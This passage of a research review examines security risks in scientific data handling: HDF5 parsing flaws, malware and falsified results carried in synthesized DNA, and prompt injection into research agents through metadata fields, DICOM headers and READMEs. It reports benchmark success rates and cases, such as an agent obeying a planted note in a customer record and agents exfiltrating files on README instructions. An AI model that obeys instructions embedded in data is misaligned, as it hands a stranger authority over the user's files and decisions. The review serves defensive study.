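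The audit also describes a long history of memory errors similar to those in HTSlib. HDF5's code repeatedly used sizes, counts and offsets (positions within the file) from files without checking them sufficiently. In version 1.8.16, for example, the number of array dimensions given in a file could make the library write outside its memory, possibly allowing an attacker to run code. Such mistakes are easy to make because an HDF5 file contains many records that refer to one another, and a wrong value in one can make the library misread several others.

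Some checks exist in the source code but may be missing from the software that scientists install. Programmers often write a check as an assertion, which stops the program during testing if a condition is false. Compilers can leave assertions out of the release version to make it faster. Leaving one out is harmless if it only guards against a programmer's own mistakes, but dangerous if it is the only check on a number from a file.

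By a cursory estimate, HDF5 contains 50 to 100 suspect assertions. Heber and Pourmal sensibly do not count these as vulnerabilities, since another check may cover the same value or the code may be unreachable. In one case, a development version of HDF5 2.3.0 compiled without assertions crashed because it divided by a record size of zero. It was not yet known whether any supported release crashes in the same way, so this observation is one of the four without a rating.

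### Is an HDF5 file inert?

Heber and Pourmal conclude that "HDF5 input is not necessarily inert data." A file may determine how much memory a program reserves, which other files it opens and which plugins it needs. Many HDF5 files hold only arrays and notes, and a correctly written reader can open them without side effects, but a program can't assume this about a file from an unknown source.

The audit's account of who is responsible is more open to dispute. It calls for immediate action only from services like Hugging Face's, not from the HDF Group, which Heber runs. There is a good argument for this division, since the library could not detect that a file came from a stranger or that the server held secrets, while the service's operators could have known both.

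However, the library's design made the safe choice difficult. The maintainers of h5py, the main Python package for HDF5, found that checking each dataset for external storage was possible but laborious. They had no direct way to forbid it, so they asked the HDF5 developers for one. Even if operators are responsible for the decision, they can reasonably expect the library to provide a setting to disable external storage. Heber nearly concedes this when he writes that "working as designed" does not resolve the issue.

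### Validation and permission

Heber and Pourmal propose that the library decode a file's bytes into a simple intermediate form and validate it before building any internal objects. The validation would cover individual records, whole objects and the references between them, because a record can look correct alone and still contradict another. Actions with side effects, such as opening outside files or loading plugins, would then need separate permission.

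Validation should prevent many memory errors, but it would not have stopped the files at Hugging Face, because they were valid. The separate permission would have helped, but only if the service had withheld it. The current library may also act on a reference before validating it. The audit mentions a reported case in which HDF5 opens an external file before checking the record that describes which part to read, though this has not yet been investigated.

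To make permissions manageable, the audit proposes four profiles, which are sets of rules that a program selects when it opens a file. "Legacy" and "trusted-fast" would accept some ambiguous older files. "Forensic" would accept them with a warning, for people inspecting a suspicious file. "Untrusted-strict" would reject them. For untrusted files, Heber and Pourmal recommend refusing plugins and outside data by default, and limiting memory use, the number of objects and the size of decompressed data.

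The default profile matters because it applies to every program whose developer never chooses one. Keeping the old behaviour as the default would leave thousands of existing scripts exposed, but switching to the strict profile would stop legitimate datasets spread over several files from opening. Heber wants outside access denied by default when a file crosses a trust boundary, but the library can't detect that boundary unless the calling program identifies it. The audit offers a reasonable compromise for applications, which is to allow outside data only from an approved folder and log every access.

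Strict validation can also reject files that the specification allows. HDF5 2.0 and 2.1 rejected some such files because a number in them took up more bytes than necessary. The developers later relaxed the rule. A laboratory that loses access to its own data this way may well go back to an older, less safe version, so a strict reader also has to implement the specification correctly.

Another option is to scan a file before the main program opens it. This can fail if someone replaces the file, or an outside file it refers to, between the scan and the opening. Heber and Pourmal therefore want the verdict tied to the file the program has open, and want another check when the program follows a reference. The existing scanner, part of the H5Lens project, does not do this. H5Lens already has working versions of the four profiles, but its licence prevents the HDF Group from simply copying the code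 into the HDF5 library. The audit rates the remaining work on profiles as medium and the change to the parser as large.

Heber and Pourmal state that "no proposed mitigation is shown adopted or effective." The argument for these mitigations is based on analysis of past failures, which is a good way to design a defense but does not show that it works.

Before the new profiles are available, operators can already disable HDF5 plugins and run the reader in a sandbox without access to private files, credentials or the network. The h5py maintainers recommended sandboxing for untrusted files. The audit advises any service that still follows outside references to contain the problem before processing another untrusted file, and within 24 hours at most. A sandbox doesn't depend on recognizing dangerous files, because a process can't disclose a password it can't read. If a research agent opens files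 in the same environment that holds its access keys, the operator has to move either the keys or the file reader elsewhere.

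## Exploits carried in synthesized DNA

An attacker who writes a file can choose every byte in it, but one who submits a DNA sample to a laboratory controls little more than the bases, because the sequencer writes the file. In 2017, Ney and colleagues investigated whether control of the bases was enough to take over a computer. According to UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security Lab researchers expose cybersecurity risks of DNA sequencing software* (2017), team member Tadayoshi Kohno got the idea from an online discussion of a tabloid story in which a computer virus infected a person, which led him to wonder whether the reverse could happen.

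### The 2017 experiment

The researchers designed a DNA strand that encoded a short piece of malicious code and had a commercial company synthesize it. They sequenced the strand on an ordinary Illumina machine and gave the resulting FASTQ file to a program that compresses such files. The program overflowed a buffer, connected to the researchers' server and gave them control of the computer. They knew of no earlier case of anyone compromising a computer with a DNA sample.

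The program was a copy of fqzcomp that the team had modified to add the flaw. Their version stored each compressed read in a fixed-size buffer that was too small. They also switched off the standard protections against such exploits. They called the flaw "in some sense trivial" and acknowledged that the conditions were in many ways the best an attacker could hope for. The experiment shows that working code can pass from a computer into DNA and back, but not that anyone could have attacked a real laboratory this way.

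Even under these conditions, the exploit often did not survive sequencing. A single wrong base would break it, and 76.2% of the reads had no errors. A sequencer also reads strands in either direction at random, and the code worked in only one of them. Of the error-free reads, 49.1% were in the usable direction, so 37.4% of all reads carried working code.

The modified program always overflowed on the first read in a file, so the attack worked only if that read was a good copy of the exploit. This gave each file a 37.4% chance of success. The sequencer had produced four files, one for each section of its glass flow cell. The researchers calculated an 84.5% chance that at least one file would work, and exactly one did.

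These figures come from a sample that the researchers had filled with copies of the exploit. If the exploit strand had been mixed with a patient's DNA, for instance, it would have made up a smaller share of the reads and been less likely to come first.

### From the experiment to a practical attack

To repeat this against a real laboratory, an attacker would first need a strand that a company could make and a sequencer could read. Ney and colleagues showed that this is possible for one very short exploit, but noted that all but the most trivial exploits are longer than the reads of most high-throughput sequencers, so these sequencers would break them into pieces at random.

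The strand would then have to reach a suitable machine. This is plausible because many facilities sequence samples for outside customers, and some also analyze the data.

A program in that facility would also need a flaw that bases alone can trigger, which is the weakest point in the argument. The DNA in the team's experiment could not have triggered any of the three overflows that the team found in real programs. The one in samtools depended on a malformed file header, which a DNA strand does not control. The other two required reads of more than 2,000 and 5,000 bases, while the team's sequencer was rated for 300 at most. DNA also could not trigger most of the HTSlib flaws disclosed in 2026, because they concern compression methods and indexes that software writes.

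Longer reads have made this obstacle smaller. In 2017, Illumina's short-read machines had more than 90% of the market, but portable sequencers from Oxford Nanopore, which can produce much longer reads, have since become more common.

Next, the attacker would have to defeat the protections that the researchers had switched off. Attackers do this regularly with ordinary software, but they can usually try many times and adjust their input. Each attempt with DNA means ordering a new strand and waiting for someone to sequence it.

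Finally, the attacker would have to strike immediately after sequencing, because the malware would cause a glitch that most sequencing centers would notice and fix, according to Nextgov's *These Scientists Took Over a Computer by Encoding Malware in DNA* (2017). The geneticist Yaniv Erlich, who raised this point in the article, had encoded a computer virus in DNA earlier that year, though not one that would launch when sequenced. He liked the team's creativity but called the exploit "unrealistic".

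The researchers had defended their use of a deliberately flawed program in the paper. They mainly wanted to study the problems peculiar to DNA, and they considered such a target acceptable because real programs were also poorly secured. Erlich agreed that the field's security standards were "relatively relaxed". He also mentioned a rumor that ransomware had hit a large research institution because it had kept the default passwords on its sequencing machines.

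Poor security across the field makes it more likely that a usable flaw exists somewhere, but it doesn't help an attacker whose code arrives in pieces. The rumor, if true, also suggests that there are much easier ways in. Ney and colleagues point to one, the Sequence Read Archive, which they call "an easy attack vector". Anyone with an account can submit files to it.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "unrealistic" suggests. Kohno told Nextgov that the present threat was "very small", and Lee Organick, another of the researchers, said that a malicious attempt "might not work". The project's University of Washington website, *Computer Security and Privacy in DNA Sequencing*, describes such attacks as difficult in practice and reports no evidence of any. According to R&D World, the researchers also conceded that the technique was "arguably not the first thing an adversary might attempt".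 They argued for fixing the software before attackers took an interest, which doesn't depend on the DNA exploit being practical.

Recent evidence also supports fixing the sequencing equipment. The University of Florida (2025) announced that its researchers had found three flaws in Oxford Nanopore's MinION portable sequencer and its software. Two could let an unauthorized user copy or alter DNA data unnoticed, and the third could halt sequencing. These are ordinary weaknesses in a computerized device, and an attacker could exploit them without specially crafted DNA.

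### Reads that leak between samples

Laboratories often sequence many samples together to save money. They attach a short DNA tag, called an index, to the fragments from each sample, and software later uses the tags to sort the reads into separate files. A few reads end up in the wrong file, for example when two clusters of DNA overlap on the flow cell or the machine misreads a tag.

Ney and colleagues found reads in the wrong sample's file in their own results. Their exploit had shared a sequencing run with seven other samples, and they got permission to examine the data from one of them. They found 112 reads from that sample in their own file, about 0.007% of its data. The exploit sequence also appeared 37 times in the other sample's file, 30 of them without errors.

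A hostile strand can therefore end up in the data of a laboratory that never accepted it. But leakage would have been a very unreliable way to deliver the 2017 exploit. The other sample contained 1.5 million different sequences, so the chance that an intact copy came first in the file was at most about 1 in 50,000.

Leaked reads are more useful for falsifying a result. Ney, Organick and colleagues (2021), in *DNA Sequencing Flow Cells and the Security of the Molecular-Digital Interface*, sequenced a synthetic sample alongside DNA from a woman without the sickle cell mutation. Standard analysis software then classified her as a carrier because of just 559 leaked reads out of the 98.4 million in her file. Random leakage at that rate would have been harmless, with the reads scattered across the genome, but these all covered the same place.

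The experiment favored the attacker in one way, because only two samples shared the run and the attacker's supplied about half the reads. But the woman's DNA had been read more times than usual, which should have made her result harder to change. In simulations, the false result persisted when the researchers removed up to 60% of the leaked reads. They thought it would be difficult to make a healthy person appear to have the disease itself, because too many genuine reads remained. An attacker would also rarely know whose samples were in the same run.

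Typical leakage rates range from 0.01% to 1%. Giving each sample two unique tags instead of one reduces the rate to around 0.001%, but the attack succeeded at a leakage rate of about 0.0006%. Discarding reads whose tags the machine read with low confidence worked better. It removed the false mutation and left genuine variants nearby intact, although the researchers did not establish whether it would work as well across a whole genome. They also found that the targeted position had about a thousand times more reads than any other in the combined data, so a facility could detect the attack by checking all its samples together, though this may take too much computing to do routinely.

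An attacker who supplies the sample doesn't need leakage. The University of Washington's *UW DNA Sequencing Security Study* summarizes later work in which researchers added synthetic DNA to saliva and changed the results reported by a popular consumer genetic testing service. In both studies, the software worked correctly on false biological data, and the resulting files could have accurate descriptions.

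### Screening DNA for hostile code

Companies that synthesize DNA already check orders for dangerous biological sequences. Ney and colleagues encouraged research on checking orders for computer code too, but warned that this could be difficult. Security researchers had struggled to recognize malicious code in other kinds of data, and some had shown that it could be disguised as grammatical English.

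Two later studies tried to detect such code after sequencing instead. *Genetic similarity of biological samples to counter bio-hacking of DNA-sequencing functionality* (Islam, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that inserted code makes a sequence less similar to others from the same species. The researchers took human DNA sequences from a public NCBI database and used a computer to replace a random part of each with encoded commands. Their method reduced every sequence to 20 numbers describing its repeating patterns, then classified it according to the most similar stored examples.

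The method detected up to about 90% of the insertions based on the 2017 exploit, and up to 95% overall. Accuracy improved as the collection of known examples grew, and was highest when that collection held 90% of the available data. A laboratory that receives samples from many species would therefore need a very large collection. The size of the test is uncertain because the abstract gives 506 samples, but the counts for the three cell types add up to 406.

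*Using deep learning to detect digitally encoded DNA trigger for Trojan malware* (Islam, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a different attack, in which malware already hidden in the laboratory's software activates when it finds the attacker's network address in a DNA sample. This attack does not require a memory error, but it assumes that the attacker has already done the hardest part, which is planting the malware. Someone who can do that usually has simpler ways to activate it.

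Researchers trained a neural network to distinguish natural reads from reads with an address inserted. The natural reads came from the published sequences of 716 *E. coli* plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA. At best, the network classified 99.9% to 100% of the test reads correctly. Its accuracy fell when the inserted data were spread more thinly among natural bases, especially if the data were also encrypted with a key not used in training.

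Even the best result is probably too optimistic. The researchers drew 10,000 natural reads from a pool of only 4,356, so many reads appeared more than once. If they then split the data at random without removing duplicates, about four in five of the natural reads in the test set would also have been in the training set, and a network can do well on those by memorizing them.

Both studies also used test sets in which about half the sequences were hostile, whereas almost none would be in a real laboratory. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean reads would raise about 800 false alarms in a run the size of the 2017 experiment. The 2022 team had two of their strands synthesized and sequenced, but they tested the detector on simulated insertions.

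A related tool, *Synsor* (Tay, Didi and colleagues, 2024), identifies engineered DNA in sequencing data for biosecurity. It might flag a synthetic strand, but many laboratories work with engineered DNA every day, so the flag would not be evidence of a computer attack. For the attack demonstrated in 2017, correcting the program's length check is a better defense than any of these detectors because it works however the code is disguised and produces no false alarms on ordinary DNA.

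### Sequenced DNA and language models

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated sequenced DNA delivering an instruction that a language model obeyed. The 2017 exploit involved no language model, so it is not an example. The lack of a demonstration is only modest evidence that the attack is impractical, since few people may have tried it.

At least one recent system keeps raw sequences away from its language models. *BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that manage a sequencing analysis from quality control to the final report. Established programs align the reads and identify variants. The language models read quality reports, alignment statistics, variant records, annotation tables and program logs, then decide what to do next. Bandara and colleagues distinguish these models from genomic language models such as DNABERT, which are trained on DNA sequences.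 BaseCamp is only one design, but its division of labor makes sense for any research agent because specialist programs process millions of reads far more reliably than a general language model can.

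## Metadata fields that bring free text to a model

A language model that never reads raw sequences may still read the text that describes them. A stranger's text in a metadata field can influence a model only if the stranger can write to the field, the text survives any processing, and a model reads it. Fields differ on all three points. For example, whoever creates a FASTA file can write anything in its headers, but some programs discard most of that text before a model reads the results.

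| Field | Who can write it | What may remove it | How a model may come to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTA header | The file's creator | Programs that keep only the identifier | An agent prints the start of the file |
| mmCIF text field | The depositor, subject to the PDB's review | Programs that extract only the atoms' positions | A database tool returns the record |
| DICOM comment or description | Scanner operators and hospital software | Removal of personal details, or conversion to an ordinary image | A tool returns the header |
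| HDF5 attribute | The file's creator | Conversion to another format | An agent lists the file's contents |
| Repository sample description | The submitter | Very little, since the repository publishes the text itself | A model reads it to classify or select samples |

### Who can write to the fields

Nobody checks the headers or attributes of a file that a laboratory puts on its own website. Public archives check submissions, but mostly for technical and scientific errors. Staff at GenBank, NCBI's archive of annotated sequences, look for problems such as contamination or a misnamed organism, and may edit the definition line. GEO's curators check submissions for completeness, but submitters can change a record later, so an agent may read text that no curator has seen.

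The PDB's curators process every new structure before release, and validation software checks the molecule's geometry and its fit to the experimental data. Pope points out that this validation is meant to ensure scientific quality and does not consider deliberate misuse. A curator would probably question a sentence plainly addressed to a machine, but a plausible false statement about the molecule would be harder to spot. (The older PDB file format has numbered "remark" lines for such prose, while mmCIF mainly uses named text fields.)

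Sample descriptions get the least attention relative to their number. The SRA and GEO link to BioSample, a shared database of sample records that held over 40 million entries in November 2024. Ikeda, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of biological terms using large language models*, call manual curation at that scale impractical. Submitters describe each sample in pairs of labels and values, such as "tissue" and "leaf". They can choose a package that requires certain labels or a generic package that requires none. Ikeda and colleagues cite earlier research finding that 85% of records use the generic package.

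Submitters often ignore even the recommended vocabulary. BioSample's packages call for disease names from a standard list, but only 148,876 of the 595,177 human samples with a disease label (25%) had a value that matched the list. Among so many nonstandard values, unusual text would not stand out.

DICOM headers can hold long passages of free text. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.5 2026c* (2026), which defines the standard's data types, allows up to 10,240 characters in a "long text" field, which can contain several paragraphs, and about four gigabytes in an "unlimited text" field. Scanner software fills in many fields automatically, but operators control others. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026b* (2026) gives the example of an operator who adds a patient's age and a doctor's name to a scan's description, perhaps because the scanner's interface has no other place for them.

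A stranger therefore needs a way to get a scan into the hospital's system, such as preparing a file elsewhere and having the hospital import it, or sending it to an image server that accepts commands from the internet. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), a study of such servers, includes storing false records and replacing genuine ones in its threat model. This describes what an attacker with such access could do and is not evidence that anyone has done it.

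### Losing text on the way

Text in a data file may not remain through the end of an analysis. The aligner BWA normally keeps only the part of a read's header before the first space, so any description after that space is lost. Other tools keep descriptions because scientists need them. For example, gget virus, which Luebbert and colleagues built to help agents retrieve virus sequences, includes relevant information from GenBank records in its output.

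Converting a file to another format may keep some metadata and lose the rest. In *Agentic Discovery Transfer Enables Cross-Cancer Discovery at Scale*, an agent converts .h5ad files into objects for Seurat, another single-cell analysis package, and keeps all the metadata about each cell. But .h5ad files store that metadata as arrays, not as HDF5 attributes, so a note attached as an attribute might still be lost.

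The DICOM standard includes a confidentiality profile that removes text, though its purpose is privacy. A hospital can apply it to copies of scans before sharing them for research or teaching. The basic profile removes most comments and descriptions, but an option lets the hospital keep them after removing personal details. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a public collection of scans, has used this profile to clean header fields.

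Cleaning text for privacy may not remove an instruction, since an instruction need not mention any patient. NEMA suggests keeping only words known to be useful and safe, which probably would remove it but requires a large dictionary. *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding From Multi-Granular Language Learning* (2025), a paper on training medical image models, reports that 97 different descriptions covered over 138,000 studies in one US imaging collection, but the remaining studies had another 1,300 descriptions.

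NEMA also mentions removing every description and comment except the series description, which scanners usually fill in automatically. This field holds at most 64 characters, which would leave little room for an instruction. However, the profile produces a separate copy and does not replace the original scan. An agent working on a public research collection may therefore see much less free text than one working inside a hospital.

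### Pope's marker study

Pope's simulation tracks text through an entire workflow. The imagined attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a collaborator or an upstream repository, who has no special system access and exploits no software flaw. Pope's Python code generated artificial FASTA and mmCIF files and placed harmless marker strings in FASTA headers, mmCIF remarks or protein sequences.

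The files passed through five simulated stages. The code first read the data and extracted the headers, then created database logs and identifiers, reformatted the data for alignment, and inserted them into a job script for a computing cluster. In the last stage, it displayed the data or combined them with data from other sources. After each stage, the code recorded whether the marker was still present.

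| Test | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker in a FASTA header | Success: survived all stages |
| 2 | Marker in an mmCIF remark | Success: fully preserved |
| 3 | Marker inside a protein sequence | Partial: only one sequence kept it |
| 4 | Database logging | Success |
| 5 | Conditions in which a program might run the marker | Negative control: nothing ran |
| 6 | Formatting by an alignment service | Success |
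| 7 | Script for a computing cluster | Partial: survived but never activated |
| 8 | Visualization | Success: logs showed it intact |
| 9 | Input to an AI model | Partial: preserved and extended |
| 10 | Sharing between databases | Success |

The nine workflows in which markers survived include six successes and three partial successes. The negative control tested whether the workflow would execute a marker, not whether the marker would survive. The workflow did not execute it, but could hardly have done so, since the markers were inert and no stage interpreted them as commands. A more informative control would have used a stage known to strip free text, to confirm that the code reported the marker as gone.

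A bigger problem is that Pope wrote the code for each stage, so a marker survived a stage if Pope had written that stage to copy it. Pope states that the simulation reflects experiments with mainstream tools but does not describe those experiments, because a description could help attackers. The precaution is reasonable, but it means readers can't check how closely the simulated stages resemble real databases and alignment services. The results also can't show how often text survives in practice, since Pope chose the ten conditions and the code produced the same outcome every time.

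The ninth test is hard to interpret. In the paper's methods, a stand-in for the AI model detected markers and generated no biological content. But according to the results, ProtGPT2, a language model that generates protein sequences, preserved and extended the markers. Pope explains that the simulation reflects ProtGPT2's known behavior but elsewhere lists the model among the study's research subjects, so this result may come from the experiments the paper leaves out.

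Even a real run of ProtGPT2 would show little about research agents. The model generates a protein by continuing the sequence it receives, so a marker in the input would reappear in the output even if the model did not follow it as an instruction. Pope also chose markers that did not resemble any known system instruction, and no agent had a chance to act on one.

The study makes a reasonable case that odd text can pass through many programs when each one copies fields it has no reason to interpret. How far the text would get in a particular laboratory depends on the software used there.

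### Which fields models read

Researchers have already used models to read repository descriptions. Ikeda and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, an openly available model, the labels and values from BioSample records and asked it whether each sample was a cell line (cells that laboratories grow indefinitely) and, if so, which one. In a test on 600 human samples, the methods that used the model outperformed an established rule-based method.

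Free text in the metadata was a large part of the reason for using a model. Ikeda and colleagues describe a wheat sample that was taken from a leaf but whose protocol also mentioned seeds. A program that matches keywords could easily classify the sample as a seed, whereas a person reading the whole description would not. Removing all the prose to prevent injection would also remove the information researchers wanted the model to find.

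*Conserved heavy/light contacts and germline preferences*, an antibody study, used the model Gemma to identify relevant datasets from project descriptions in a European sequence archive. Researchers then reviewed the selected projects by hand, which would catch a project included because of a misleading description but not one the model had wrongly left out. In *scBaseCamp*, a preprint on the collection that Arc Institute released as scBaseCount, agents also extract metadata from public records.

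Agents can receive such text without anyone choosing a particular field. Snyk's *database-lookup* (2026) is an automated security audit of an add-on that lets agents query public databases. It reports that the add-on puts raw records into the model's context, including free-text titles and descriptions written by outsiders. Snyk's *bio-database-evidence* (2026) describes a similar exposure in an add-on that consults the PDB and other sources. Snyk rated both as medium risks based on reviews of the add-ons, not on successful attacks. Benchling's commercial software gives laboratories AI agents that can consult UniProt, a protein database, and PubMed, an index of biomedical papers.

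Models can read the contents of .h5ad files and DICOM headers too. In the cancer study that converted .h5ad files, a second agent listed every metadata column with sample values, so text in those columns could enter its context. *ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for radiology agents, includes one tool that returns a scan's study description and another that returns all of an image's header fields. An agent that calls the second tool to locate an image in the body will also receive any comments in the header.

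Some systems limit the harm that injected text can do. In the BioSample study, a program matched Llama's answers against a list of known cell lines, so an injected instruction could probably have done little more than mislabel a sample.

### Radiologists' warnings about DICOM headers

At the European Congress of Radiology in Vienna in March 2026, Brendan Kelly, a radiology fellow at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, warned about instructions hidden in medical files. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends) quotes him as saying that PDFs can carry such instructions, "but DICOM headers are a particular vulnerability." *Do No Harm* (MedicalExpo e-Magazine, 2026) reports his concern that hospital agents may process headers along with PDFs and health records, and that instructions from an untrusted source could then spread from one system to another.

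AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* calls such instructions "invisible to the human eye". A person can open the header and read them, but a radiologist looking at a scan has little reason to check every field. The warning is plausible, since the format allows long comments and agents can have tools that return them.

None of the three articles mentions a measurement involving headers. In the experiment discussed at the session, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in the medical images themselves. Their paper, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, lists metadata as another possible carrier. *OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also concerns text inside images and reports tests of ten models on 600 brain scans.

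The closest measurement of how headers affect models used false information instead of instructions. In *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, Avelar (2026) asked models whether two versions of a chest CT scan covered the same part of the body without missing slices. Avelar created 180 defective pairs by editing each of 60 matching pairs in three ways. When a model correctly identified a defect from the image alone, Avelar then added a one-line header summary that falsely reported the pair as complete.

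The false summary changed more answers when it came after the model had already answered. When the summary accompanied the image, with the two scans aligned on a common scale, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 2% of the defective pairs it had previously rejected. It accepted 91% when the summary came after its answer. The figures were 0% and 21% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 43% and 100% for Nemotron-3.5-VL. The order matters for agents because they often judge an image first and request its metadata later. When Avelar delivered the summary as tool output, it overturned 52% to 99% of correct rejections, depending on the model and how the images were displayed.

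Haiku's 91% calls for some caution. The model also rejected 55% of the sound pairs from the image alone, so some of its correct rejections may have been luck. But the pattern was the same when Avelar counted only defects for which the model had accepted the unedited pair. The models reversed none of 1,072 correct rejections when they were only asked to confirm their decisions, so they were not giving way to just any follow-up question.

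The numbers in the false summary seem to have mattered. A statement that the pair was complete, without numbers, overturned at most 5% of the Claude models' correct rejections, though it overturned 30% to 44% of Nemotron's. So a precise false value in a header may be more dangerous than a sentence of prose, at least for some models. But trusting the header is often sensible. When Avelar supplied a true summary after Haiku had wrongly rejected a sound pair, Haiku corrected itself in all 56 cases.

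These results show that false header information can change a model's decision, but Avelar's summaries contained no commands, and most were synthetic lines rather than raw DICOM fields. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, placed commands in the metadata of X-ray records that a medical reporting system retrieved, and 31% of the attacks succeeded against the original design. The records came from the system's own knowledge base, so an attacker would have needed inside access or control of the software that filled it. No published study appears to have measured how often agents obey instructions in actual DICOM headers.

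## Whether agents obey instructions found in data

Apart from Kearns's test with X-ray records, few experiments have placed commands in scientific metadata, so most of the evidence comes from tests with web pages, e-mails and code. Published success rates range from almost zero to about 90%, depending on the model, the agent's task and the injected instruction.

### Why models follow embedded text

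A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Its developer then trains it on examples of requests and good responses, so that a scientist can ask for an analysis in plain English. As a result, the model learns to act on text that reads like a request, and a request in a data file can read exactly like one from the user.

Training a model to give tool output less authority works only if the model can tell which text is tool output, so any sign of where the text came from helps. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by having 13 models summarize web pages containing injections, across 5,200 trials. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the injection in up to 8% of trials, with the highest rates among smaller models. When the page kept its structure, they followed it in 0.2%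 to 1.1% of trials.

Text from scientific files can also lose its structure. For example, a VCF file puts descriptions in quotation marks, but a tool may pass only the words to the model.

Users often want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions, so the agent can't always decide whether to obey a sentence by knowing who wrote it. Someone who asks an agent to install a program also wants it to follow the installation guide. The agent then has to judge whether each step in the guide helps install the program. For example, a step that sends a file to a server might be a normal part of the installation, or it might be theft.

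Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is someone whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow, such as its user. The term fits an agent that treats a stranger's text as if it had the user's authority. Chu classified the papers alone, so other reviewers might have found more than one cause. However, Google DeepMind has described the problem similarly, acknowledging that models "sometimes struggle to differentiate" a user's real instructions from commands in retrieved data (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

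### Benchmarks and system cards

Two 2024 benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, helped establish how researchers measure the problem. Both test agents that use tools, so a successful injection leads to an action and not just a bad answer. In InjecAgent, the hostile instructions arrive in changing content such as search results. AgentDojo gives agents personal-assistant work, such as handling e-mail and calendars. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Told Me to Do It* that neither benchmark covers the documentation that comes with software.

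Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. The table shows 2026 figures from VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026), *Prompt Injection Robustness* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Broadly, an attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants in a test environment. The safeguards in the table are protections added around the model.

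| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | Up to 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
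| Claude Mythos Preview | External benchmark with 19 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average over all attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

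On the graphical interface, the reported success rate of attacks against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and practically all within 200. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios, while in others almost every attempt failed. If so, the average doesn't describe either kind of scenario well.

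An attacker who deposits a data file in a repository usually can't watch an agent read it and then revise the text, so the success rate for a single attempt is the better guide to how one agent would respond. But many agents may read a popular dataset, and an attacker who doesn't care which laboratory is affected needs only one of them to comply.

The setting also matters, since the same model resisted every attack in one environment and often failed in another. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but had a higher attack success rate in coding. It may be less resistant, or it may have faced harder attacks.

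Claude models have nonetheless improved quickly on the external benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 failed on about 18% of single attempts and Mythos Preview on 0.1%, and Mythos Preview's failure rate stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 later achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them describes that model as the company's most robust to date on an external test of indirect injection.

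Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

OpenAI's results show that a model's resistance to hostile users is a poor guide to its resistance to hostile files. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks. According to TechRepublic, indirect instructions can arrive in uploaded files, code repositories, e-mails and web pages, and the percentages don't measure the probability of a breach in real use.

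Claude's 0.41% and GPT's 3.77% cannot be used to rank the two, because the companies used different attacks and environments. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that the developers disclose different things. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covers an external benchmark, an automated attack tool and an internal browser test with 129 environments, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google splits its safety reporting for Gemini 3 between a model card and a separate report. The independent tests of Gemini described below used older versions.

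A low average also doesn't rule out failures in ordinary-looking situations. Reco, a security vendor, placed a false internal note in a customer record and had an agent running Claude Fable 5 read it. The agent's instructions said to treat such fields as data and never follow commands in them, but it followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's business. One case doesn't establish a failure rate, but the command was in a database field much like a sample description in a repository.

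Most of these models already have successors. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the Fable 5 figure is two versions out of date.

### READMEs as a source of commands

Research agents often have to read a README before they can use a dataset or install an analysis program. Kao and colleagues collected 500 READMEs from GitHub and inserted instructions to send a private file to someone else. The READMEs came from projects in five programming languages, and each project had at least ten stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. A computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 then carried out the setup steps in the altered files.

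The attack succeeded in up to 85% of runs. A run counted as a success only if private data reached an outside server, so sending a placeholder or a harmless file counted as a failure. The results for each main condition are averages over three random samples of 200 READMEs. The programming language and the position of the instruction within the file made little difference.

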